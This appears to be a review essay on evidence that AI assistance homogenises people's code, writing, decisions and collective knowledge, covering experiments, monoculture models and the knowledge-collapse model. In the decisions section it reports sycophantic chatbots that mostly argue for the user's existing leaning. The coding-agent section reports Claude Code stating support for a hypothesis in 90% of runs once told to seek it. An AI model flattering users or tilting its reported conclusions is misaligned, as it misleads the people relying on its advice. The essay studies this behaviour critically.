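His measure of wording, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), counts items in the code, such as variable names and commands, and pairs of neighbouring items. It gives rare items more weight, so two programs that share an unusual variable name count as more alike than two that share a common command. His measure of approach uses embeddings from a model built to find code that does a particular job.

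To check that the measures differed as intended, Burtch wrote 25 programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables. A distance of 0 means that two programs are identical by that measure.

| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

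The average distance in wording between real submissions was steady at about 0.78 before ChatGPT's release, then fell by about 0.0017 a month. Burtch also estimated the number of independent directions in which submissions varied, using the formula Wright and colleagues applied to groups of claims, with p now the share of the variation in each direction. For wording, the number was about 33 before the release, and its monthly trend dropped by 0.16 afterwards. For approach, it was about 25 and did not change significantly.

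Variable and library names converged, as did routine commands for loading and plotting data, but commands that call machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch found the same pattern among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the result.

Burtch found no clear convergence in approach, but his data do not rule it out. He estimates that the average distance between approaches fell by 0.0007 a month relative to the earlier trend, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. That range includes a decline as steep as the one in wording. Contests with more AI-written comments in the code also had slightly more similar approaches, though the association was only about half as strong as for wording. A second embedding model supports Burtch's finding, with an estimate close to zero. Wording probably converged more than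 approach did, and any convergence in approach was probably small.

The choice of random seed is an extreme case of convergence. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. The share rose by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.23 points a month afterwards. Burtch gives the later figure as 0.92, but in his regression that is the increase over the earlier trend, so the two must be added. Submissions with comments that looked AI-written were also more likely to use 42, after he accounted for author and contest. He hid the seeds before measuring similarity, so they do not contribute to the convergence in wording.

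### What people delegate and what they specify

Burtch suggests that people's work becomes more alike in the parts they leave to the model but stays varied in the parts they specify. A programmer may ask for a particular algorithm without mentioning the random seed or how to load the data. The model then fills in those details in much the same way for everyone. He cites a 2026 trial by Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

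An advertising experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) also suggests that people's work becomes more alike when they delegate more of it to a model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* reports that the ads became 60% more similar in meaning when people had a model ghostwrite them, and 32% more similar when they had it review them. The light users in the essay trial fit this pattern, although they chose to be light users.

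But this explanation assumes that a model doesn't change what the user has specified. The student whose essay went to Claude Haiku had supplied a conclusion, and the request was only for better grammar. Users who delegate the wording can therefore end up delegating some of the content too, unless they read the result closely enough to notice the changes. This could also explain why review alone made the ads more alike.

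What people delegate also depends on the task. Burtch gives the example of a developer who wants a bug fixed but doesn't care how, and so leaves the method to the model. Others may defer to the model because they think it knows better. Kaggle contestants have a reason to keep control of their approach, since they are competing for a place on a leaderboard. In routine work few people gain anything by being different, so approaches might converge there even though they hardly did on Kaggle.

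Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, where detection software had classified 21% of all reviews as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews commented on reproducibility far more often than the human reviews, and on clarity less often. Their average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, a gap of 0.3 points that the paper's abstract wrongly describes as a full point. Some reviewers had apparently delegated even the choice of what makes a paper good, although the conference forbade them to generate reviews with AI.

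All this evidence is indirect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes to work that AI mostly produces. A direct test would randomly assign people to specify either the idea or the wording, leave the rest to a model, and measure how much the ideas and the wording vary.

### How far similar wording is evidence of similar thought

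*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, found almost the reverse of the Kaggle result in personal statements by 372,793 applicants to American universities. After ChatGPT's release, applicants' words became more diverse but their ideas became less diverse, both within each essay and between applicants. Admissions may have changed in other ways over the same years, but three controlled experiments also found that using AI had this effect. Readers rated the newer essays as more creative, apparently because of their varied vocabulary.

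This need not contradict the decline in stylistic variety that Sourati and colleagues found. In their data, too, the average text scored higher on the complexity measures after ChatGPT, but the texts differed less from one another. If everyone's essay uses a wide vocabulary, each essay looks richer than before, and the essays also become more alike in richness.

Differences in what people delegate to the model might explain why the applicants' ideas converged and the contestants' approaches did not. A contestant often has a method in mind, whereas an applicant may not know what to write about and ask the model for a theme. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, but researchers could check by comparing what the two groups ask for.

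Similar wording is therefore good evidence that people used the same tools, but weak evidence that they think alike. Varied wording doesn't show that they think differently either, as the admissions essays demonstrate. Experiments that measure meaning directly are a better guide, and they suggest that the ideas people submit become slightly more alike. But someone can submit a model's idea without adopting it. To find out whether people's own thinking has changed, researchers have to give them a new problem to solve without the model, as Liu and colleagues did with their 61 students. Repeating that experiment with many more people and several kinds of problem would tell us more than another large comparison of published texts.

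## Do people's decisions become more alike when they take model advice?

Decisions are a stricter test than essays because a person who decides how much money to invest or give away bears the consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how a chatbot's advice affects such choices. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, chosen at random from 30. For example, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or named a price for two bags of coffee. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the answer could affect someone's real earnings.

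### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, they then decided straight away. In another third, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary ChatGPT. In the rest, they talked with a chatbot that the researchers had also told to help people feel confident in their leaning. The researchers randomly assigned the treatment for each task and whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each conversation opened with a ready-made message stating the person's leaning, and few people edited that message.

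Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might be relevant to the tasks and used a language model to record which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of its points supported the user's leaning. People on opposite sides still moved closer together, although sycophancy might be expected to push them further apart.

The table compares each chatbot with no chat. Apart from the first row, the numbers are in standard deviations of the answers people gave without a chat.

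| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its points that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices of people who leaned high | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Change in choices of people who leaned low | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap between these two groups | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Change in size of errors on tasks with a right answer | −0.122 | −0.097 |
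| Change in certainty on tasks without a right answer | +0.127 | +0.196 |

Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned high averaged 1.03 standard deviations above those of people who leaned low. After an ordinary chat, the gap was 0.81, about a fifth smaller. It shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten of these decreases were statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold. The only statistically significant increase was for the price of coffee.

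The gap was about the same with the more sycophantic chatbot as without a chat. Sycophancy therefore did affect participants, since adding more of it cancelled most of the narrowing. But even a chatbot instructed to encourage people did not make their choices differ more.

Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. Of these, 82.3% predicted that the gap would grow. Only six predicted both that it would shrink and that sycophancy would make it shrink less.

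The ordinary chatbot was also fairly typical. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every one gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the chatbot in the experiment. Participants did not want more flattery either, and rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful. But they were making small decisions about money and prices, and Conlon and Schwardmann concede that sycophancy may have more effect where someone's identity or ego is at stake. A quarrel with a partner is closer to that situation than a decision about a bag of coffee.

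### What the gap measures

The gap between the two groups can shrink without people's choices varying any less. Suppose two people who lean low choose 2 and 4, and two who lean high choose 6 and 8. The groups average 3 and 7, so the gap is 4. After talking to a chatbot, the person at 4 moves to 6 and the person at 6 moves to 4. The groups now average 4 and 6, so the gap has halved, but the four choices are still 2, 4, 6 and 8. The link between where people started and where they ended up has weakened.

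Conlon and Schwardmann do not report the total spread of choices, which they note can move in the opposite direction from the gap, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When half of the participants lean each way, the total variance is the variance within the two groups plus a quarter of the squared gap. The researchers scaled choices so that the total variance without a chat is 1. The gap of 1.03 accounts for 0.26 of this, and the variance within the groups for the other 0.74. A gap of 0.81 contributes 0.16. If the spread within each group stayed the same, the total variance would fall to 0.90 and the standard deviation to 0.95.

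That would be a convergence of about 5%. It would disappear if the standard deviation within each group rose by 6% or 7%, which could easily happen if the chatbot moved some people a lot and others not at all. The researchers have every individual choice, so they could settle this by publishing the standard deviations with and without a chat.

The size of the narrowing also depends heavily on three tasks that offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Someone who starts at one end of a two-point scale can only move towards the other end, so even random changes of mind shrink the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with people's certainty about them, the narrowing fell from 0.216 to 0.141, and to 0.134 in the version they compare with the experts' predictions. Decisions still became more alike, but the total spread would then fall by only about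 3%.

Averaging over 30 tasks can also hide shifts, because which option counted as high differed from task to task and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. On average, people who leaned high came down about as far as people who leaned low went up, so there seems to be almost no common shift. In the five financial tasks, however, people who leaned high came down by 0.17 standard deviations while those who leaned low hardly moved, which both narrowed the gap and lowered the average. Convergence with a shift would look like this, but the pattern may be chance, since the researchers found no significant difference in narrowing between financial and other tasks.

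### Why a flattering adviser can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people already know the arguments for what they want to do. If someone who favours the stock fund has thought mostly about returns, hearing about returns again changes little, while a single remark about losses may be new. So even when 62% of a chatbot's points agree with the person, the other 38% can have more effect.

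The ordinary chatbot may also draw both sides towards the middle, whether or not they learn anything, if it often recommends a compromise. In one published conversation, a participant was leaning towards putting little of $3 into a shared fund. The ordinary chatbot proposed "a moderate amount (like 40-50%)" as a middle-ground option, and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning put in nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot praised their caution. These are two conversations out of about 10,000, so they don't show how often the ordinary chatbot recommends a compromise.

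The experiment also had no human adviser, so we can't tell from it whether a friend would have had the same effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) included one in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Their participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first talked to GPT-5.5, some to another participant, and some to nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Maier and colleagues did not test whether the spread of donations changed.

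Their most useful result on convergence is that the model adapted its advice to the person in conversation, although it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90, and the standard deviation was £18.40, compared with their £16.30. An investigator who had only the direct answers would have predicted that millions of users would hear the same extreme recommendation.

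This weakens the case that similar answers from models lead people to similar decisions. Nearly all the model comparisons described earlier used fixed prompts with no user involved, and a model that repeats itself on fixed prompts may still give different people different advice. However, the model endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, so its advice varied partly because it agreed with what each person already thought.

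In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people reused their own model's words and ideas when they wrote advice about a dilemma, but the researchers detected no convergence between participants.

### When the model makes the choice

People can reject a model's advice, but an agent, a program that acts on a person's behalf, may book a restaurant before its user has seen the options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B*** Effect*, studied how the variety of choices changes when an agent makes them. They took 1,000 American Facebook users from a dataset collected between 2007 and 2012 and, for each user, formed 50 random pairs from the pages that user followed. GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair, both as a generic agent that knew nothing about the user and as a personalised agent that had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of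 their posts.

Both agents favoured popular pages. Compared with picking from each pair at random, the generic agent's selections were less distinctive by d = 0.21 and the personalised agent's by 0.08. But the personalised agent narrowed the range of each user's own selections more, spreading them less evenly over topics such as music and sport (a drop of d = 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent).

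Nobody in this study relied on an AI agent, although Columbia Business School, where three of the four researchers work, summarises the research as showing that people who do so make decisions more like other people's. The roughly 110,000 "real choices" are pages that people had followed years before ChatGPT existed, and the baseline is a random pick between two of them. If the users had chosen one page from each pair, they might have favoured the popular ones too.

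Matz and colleagues later added a second experiment with a better baseline. They asked 348 people to choose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts, and had GPT-5-mini choose the same number for each person. The generic agent again picked items that were much more popular than people's own choices (d = 2.20), although its selections were slightly more varied in topic. The personalised agent, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, picked items that were less popular than the person's own choices (d = 0.74). Its selections covered as many topics as people's own but appealed to a narrower range of personalities.

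So personalisation reversed the pull towards popular items, whereas on Facebook it had only softened it. But popularity measures convergence only indirectly, because an agent that recommended the same obscure film to everyone would score as highly distinctive. Most versions of the personalised agent also failed to preserve differences between people, since participants with unusual taste were generally no more likely than others to get an unusual selection.

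The same experiment included a small test of advice. Before people chose, the researchers arranged the catalogue at random, in an order set by generic ChatGPT, or in an order set by ChatGPT with information about the person. Everyone could see all 150 items. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied people's choices were, although generic ChatGPT changed both when it made the choices itself. This suggests that much of the variety remains as long as people make the final choice, but reordering a list is a weak form of advice, and a persuasive conversation might have a larger effect.

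Delegating an analysis to AI agents doesn't always narrow the range of methods either. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex use survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 research teams had already tackled. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. Codex tried about 18 statistical models per run and the human teams about 16, while Claude Code tried 53. By the paper's measures, Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams' and Claude Code's were more so. Some particular choices did narrow, since Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used the main alternative.

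The conclusions were less robust than the methods. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it reported support in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. The reports used varied methods but nearly all reached the same verdict, so comparing only the methods would have missed the convergence. The convergence here came from the instruction, so researchers hoping for opposite results could use the same agent and end up further apart.

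### Doctors, investors and peer reviewers

Much of the evidence on professional work again concerns models by themselves. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models recommended similar investments to clients with different circumstances, and GPT-5.4 models did this more than the older GPT-4o. When models could search the web, they spread each client's money more widely but gave less personal advice. Investors who all followed such advice would hold similar portfolios, but the study did not include any investors.

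Medical comparisons also don't show how often people would defer to models. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 12 models and 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 clinical cases. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, while a model and a physician agreed on 28% to 76%. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of preventive measures varied much less than physicians'. In one scenario with a short appointment, the median standard deviation was 0.55 for models and 1.39 for physicians. If physicians deferred to the models, their decisions would become more alike.

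*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) compares physicians' decisions with and without a model that recommends treatment for liver cancer. With the model's help, physicians became more accurate and differed less from one another. Junior doctors picked the right treatment first 73% of the time, matching or beating more experienced colleagues. The physicians seem to have differed less in how well they performed, which doesn't directly measure how similar their treatment choices were. But when many decisions have a correct answer and more people find it, their choices usually become more alike too.

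The result is harder to interpret because attending physicians, the more senior group, cut their average time per decision from 59 seconds to 27. They may have found the decisive facts sooner because the model pointed them out, or they may have stopped working through the case once they saw an answer that looked right. The gain in accuracy is consistent with either explanation.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial of peer review at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. One policy prohibited language models and another allowed reviewers limited use of them. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged.

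Studies without random assignment find larger differences. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR, another such conference, in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. This shift in scores does not show whether reviewers agree more. Abdulhai and colleagues found a larger gap for reviews that detection software had classified as AI-generated. The randomised trial compared what reviewers were allowed to do, and many may have used a model only lightly or not at all, so reviewers who hand over the whole job to a model may still produce different scores.

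The content of reviews may be converging more than the scores. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that reviewers who used a model spent more of their reviews on summary and less on originality. *Twice-Told Critiques* cites a sample of ICLR reviews in which the share of criticisms based on a paper's appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Human reviewers often skip appendices, while models draw more than half of their criticisms from them. If reviewers all adopt such criticisms, they may catch errors they used to miss, but they may also stop noticing when a paper has nothing new in it.

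### Learning or lost independence

In the seven of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks that had a right answer, the ordinary chatbot cut the average error by 0.12 standard deviations, which is the best evidence that people learned something from it. The spread of people's decisions also narrowed more among those who had misunderstood the task at first, as we would expect if the chatbot cleared up confusion, but this difference was not statistically significant.

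But people could have become more accurate just by moving their answers towards the middle. In one task, a bag of marbles is twice as likely to be the Blue Bag, with 40% red marbles, as the Red Bag, with 60%. Someone draws a red marble, and participants estimate the chance that it came from the Red Bag. In 30 draws, the Red Bag would come up 10 times and yield 6 red marbles, and the Blue Bag would come up 20 times and yield 8, so the answer is 6 out of 14, or 43%. In another task, participants set the lowest value of fish they would keep, when fish are worth between $0.10 and $10 and each cast costs $1. The best minimum is about $5.55. A chatbot that told everyone to avoid extremes would have improved many answers to both tasks without teaching anyone probability. Right answers in some of the other tasks lie further from the middle, so a breakdown of the gains by task would help show how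 much of the improvement came from understanding.

For the 23 tasks without a right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann take a rise in people's certainty that they had chosen well as a sign that people found the advice informative. Certainty rose after an ordinary chat, but it rose even more after a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot. That chatbot had a smaller effect on errors, which was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between people and tasks. This suggests that praise can make people more certain without teaching them much. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more confident that the right choice lay on the side they had started from, although it barely changed their choices.

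The narrowing was 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and 0.10 among people who used it less often. Frequent users may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot, and they may also be more willing to follow its suggestions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't control what advice the chatbot gave.

A researcher can separate learning from lost independence by making some of the advice wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being warned that some of its answers were incorrect. As the title states, their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. Learning and lost independence can therefore occur in the same people at the same time, so a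 higher average score does not rule out lost independence.

For everyday decisions, a later test without the chatbot, like the one Liu and colleagues gave their students, would show how much people had learned. Until someone runs one, the best reading of Conlon and Schwardmann's result is that people's decisions became slightly more alike, partly because people corrected mistakes, but kept most of their original differences.

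## When does relying on the same adviser make a group worse off?

Elections, market prices and committee scores combine the judgments of many people, so one person's mistake can cancel another's if they make different mistakes. When everyone takes advice from the same source, each person may become more accurate while their combined judgment becomes less accurate.

### How an average can get worse when everyone improves

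Suppose that N people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance v, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The sum of the errors has variance Nv + N(N − 1)rv, because it contains N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the group's average:

v[(1 − r)/N + r]

The term divided by N shrinks as the group grows, but the r that stands alone does not. Averaging over a large group therefore reduces the errors people make separately but not the ones they share.

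The table applies the formula to 100 people, using invented figures. Even without the adviser, they share a few errors, perhaps because they read the same news.

| | Each person's error variance (v) | Correlation (r) | Error variance of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| Fairly good shared advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.302 |
| Very good shared advice | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 |

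Fairly good advice halves each person's error variance but nearly triples the group's, while very good advice reduces both. At a correlation of 0.6, the advice has to bring v below 0.18 before the group's error variance falls. The same formula gives the earlier figure for small language models, whose 30 estimates were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

The formula leaves out shared bias, which is an average error in the same direction for everyone. If the very good advice also makes every estimate 0.3 too high, it adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected squared error of each person and of the group. Each person's error is still far lower than before, at 0.19 instead of 1, but the group's error is 0.150, which is worse than its unaided 0.109.

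Shared advice makes a group worse off mainly when the group pools its members' judgments, or when one person's choice limits what is left for the others. Many of the decisions people bring to a chatbot are never pooled. If 100 people each ask whether a symptom needs a doctor, the expected number of mistakes depends only on how accurate each person is. Correlation between their mistakes affects whether they all come at once, which matters if hospitals have to cope with them, but it does not raise the expected total.

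### Hiring from the same list

Two firms can't hire the same applicant, so one firm's choice limits the other's. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses hiring to study monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each have one vacancy. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

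An invented example with three applicants, two good and one bad, shows what can go wrong. A recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. Both order the two good applicants at random.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first takes the bad applicant 20% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm chooses between one good applicant and the bad one. Its recruiter prefers the bad one 35% of the time, which includes all the cases where the recruiter ranked that applicant first (20%) and half of the cases where the recruiter ranked that applicant second (15%). Somebody therefore hires the bad applicant 48% of the time (20% + 80% × 35%). If both firms use the algorithm, somebody hires the bad applicant whenever the algorithm does not rank that person last, which is 50%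 of the time.

The table gives one firm's chance of ending up with the bad applicant, averaged over the two possible hiring orders.

| | The other firm uses a recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 24% | 25.75% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up at 25% each, which is worse than the 24% they could have had with recruiters. The algorithm picks the top applicant better than a recruiter does, but a firm that hires second from the same list gets only the algorithm's next choice, whereas with separate recruiters it would get a fresh opinion.

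Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use even though it lowers the total quality of the people they hire. This holds under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top name on a list must on average be better than the second name on it. Second, a firm that chooses after its competitor must do better when that competitor is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

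The loss is usually small in their examples. It is about 4% in one, and in another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm scores about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss also disappears when the algorithm is much better than the recruiters. If the algorithm in the invented example ranked the bad applicant last 70% of the time, somebody would hire that person only 30% of the time. Under one standard assumption about how rankings go wrong, sharing a list makes no difference, and under another it can help.

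Later theory is fairly reassuring about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms that share a ranking can do far better if they account for competitors pursuing the same applicants than if they simply follow the list.

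Raghavan now thinks that critics have exaggerated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, and that once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. They acknowledge that the answer changes if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. Lending may be closer to that case, because a bank can refuse one person without lending to another. An algorithm that wrongly rejects a borrower could therefore keep that person from getting a loan at any bank that uses it.

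Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously. They answer that someone could combine the separate algorithms into one shared algorithm that would do at least as well as the originals, although they are unsure whether this is practical. The averaging formula shows why it could work. Suppose an adviser collects the unaided estimates of all 100 people and tells everyone the average. Each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.109 and the correlation between people's errors rises to 1, so the group's error variance stays at 0.109.

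A language model trained on the writing of millions of people resembles such an adviser, but nothing ensures that it weights their views well. It also needs people to keep making new judgments. If the 100 people adopt the average and stop making their own estimates, the adviser will have no new estimates to average when the question changes.

### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this worry into an economic model. In the model, a good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk they can afford. Context-specific knowledge in the model is worth nothing without general knowledge, and worth more as general knowledge improves.

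People acquire both context-specific and general knowledge by making an effort to learn. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system, and may also post the solution on a public forum. But each person adds little to the public stock of knowledge, so people consider only their own gain when deciding how much effort to make. When an AI adviser gives them the context-specific knowledge directly, they gain less from their own effort, so they make less of it. This is sensible for each of them, but it also reduces what they add to general knowledge.

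The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. Each generation's effort adds an amount A to the precision. The world then changes, which adds a fixed variance D to the uncertainty of the next generation:

1/(next X) = 1/(X + A) + D

Suppose that X is 5, A is 5 and D is 0.1. Then 1/10 + 0.1 is 0.2, and the next X is 1/0.2, which is again 5. People learn just enough to keep general knowledge steady. If advice from an AI reduces A to 3, the next X is about 4.4. With less general knowledge, people gain less from learning about their own situation, so the next generation makes even less effort to learn.

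Whether this decline levels off depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter and lowers the reward for effort by about 29%. At an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. At an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, so knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

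With an elasticity below 4, a more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge, but the stock always recovers from a temporary fall. There is a tipping point when the elasticity is above 4, and knowledge that falls below it never recovers. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. The AI's accurate personal advice then becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

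In the model, better AI therefore helps people at first and harms them later, so the best accuracy is below the maximum. If general knowledge has fallen too low, Acemoglu and colleagues propose temporarily banning personalised AI advice to rebuild it, then permanently capping the advice's accuracy. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, presents this as a serious option for governments.

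The cap would be hard to set even if everyone agreed on the model. In a very large community with an elasticity above 4, the best precision for the AI's advice is over 80% of the precision that causes complete collapse. A regulator aiming for that precision would have to set the cap fairly close to a threshold that nobody has measured.

### Objections to the model

Some evidence supports one step of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research finding that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The paper notes that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. Even a real decline would not show that programmers know less.

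They also object that AI can add to general knowledge, and give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins for any biologist to use. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this. In an extension of their model, AI supplies a steady flow of general knowledge, so the stock can no longer reach zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. But the extension treats the flow of discoveries and the accuracy of the advice as separate quantities. If the same technical progress raises both, as seems likely, general knowledge could grow even while people make less effort.

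Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike. Real communities include experienced people who teach, write and correct others for reasons that have little to do with their own next decision. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help raising children may explain why humans evolved to live so long. Such people would keep adding to general knowledge when novices stopped. Mathematically, this has the same effect as the steady flow from AI.

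This prevents a collapse to zero, but knowledge could still settle at a low level. The objection also depends on a steady supply of experienced people. If the next generation of novices learns much less than today's experts did as novices, fewer of them will become experts. A model with overlapping generations could show whether experts stop the decline or only delay it.

Another weak point is the assumption that advice is useless to someone without general knowledge. This fits a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but not how the disease works better than it fits an investor. An AI that recommends how much to put in each fund, or makes the trades itself, has already combined general and specific knowledge, so its client can benefit without understanding bonds. That client would depend completely on the adviser and be unable to notice its mistakes. This is a real danger, but it is different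 from the advice becoming worthless.

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third, which is a strong response. Doctors and engineers have to meet professional standards whatever a chatbot can do, and Acemoglu and colleagues agree that such rules make effort less elastic, but people learning about their own pensions face no such rules. Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how much people contribute to public sources as AI assistants reach different firms at different times. They warn that this would capture short-term responses better than lasting ones.

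They also propose testing whether AI recommendations get worse in fields that have passed the tipping point, which they call the model's most distinctive prediction. This prediction follows from their simplified version, in which the AI draws on the general knowledge that people are losing. In the original model, the accuracy of the AI's personal advice is fixed, so an AI that kept performing well during a collapse would not be evidence against that model.

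Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model can't represent new kinds of skill that AI creates, and that people since Plato have wrongly predicted that new technologies would ruin the mind. That record is a reason for caution about new predictions of this kind, although they concede that AI may differ because it can replace reasoning itself. They would rather help people pool what they know than make AI worse, because no company wants to make its own product worse.

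Better pooling of human knowledge always helps in the original model too, but how people pool it matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare a single global system that combines everyone's beliefs with local systems that specialise by topic or community. Replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. This somewhat supports keeping several differently trained advisers, even if one is the best overall.

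The collapse model is therefore a good description of a possible harm that studies of individual performance would miss. It doesn't estimate how likely a collapse is, and we can't estimate that from the evidence so far.

### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

If shared advice does harm by making people's errors alike, people might do better to give their own answers before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a simple way to do this. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

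The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people, on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether an offender would be rearrested. Keeping the judgments separate was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and 4.45 points more accurate overall.

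However, nobody worked under the new procedure. Berger and colleagues took judgments that people had made without advice, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated the decisions the procedure would have produced. In practice, a person might take less care knowing that an AI was judging the same case, or a tie-breaker might take more care knowing that the case was disputed.

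The improvement comes from cases in which the AI is right and the first person is wrong. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker gave the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

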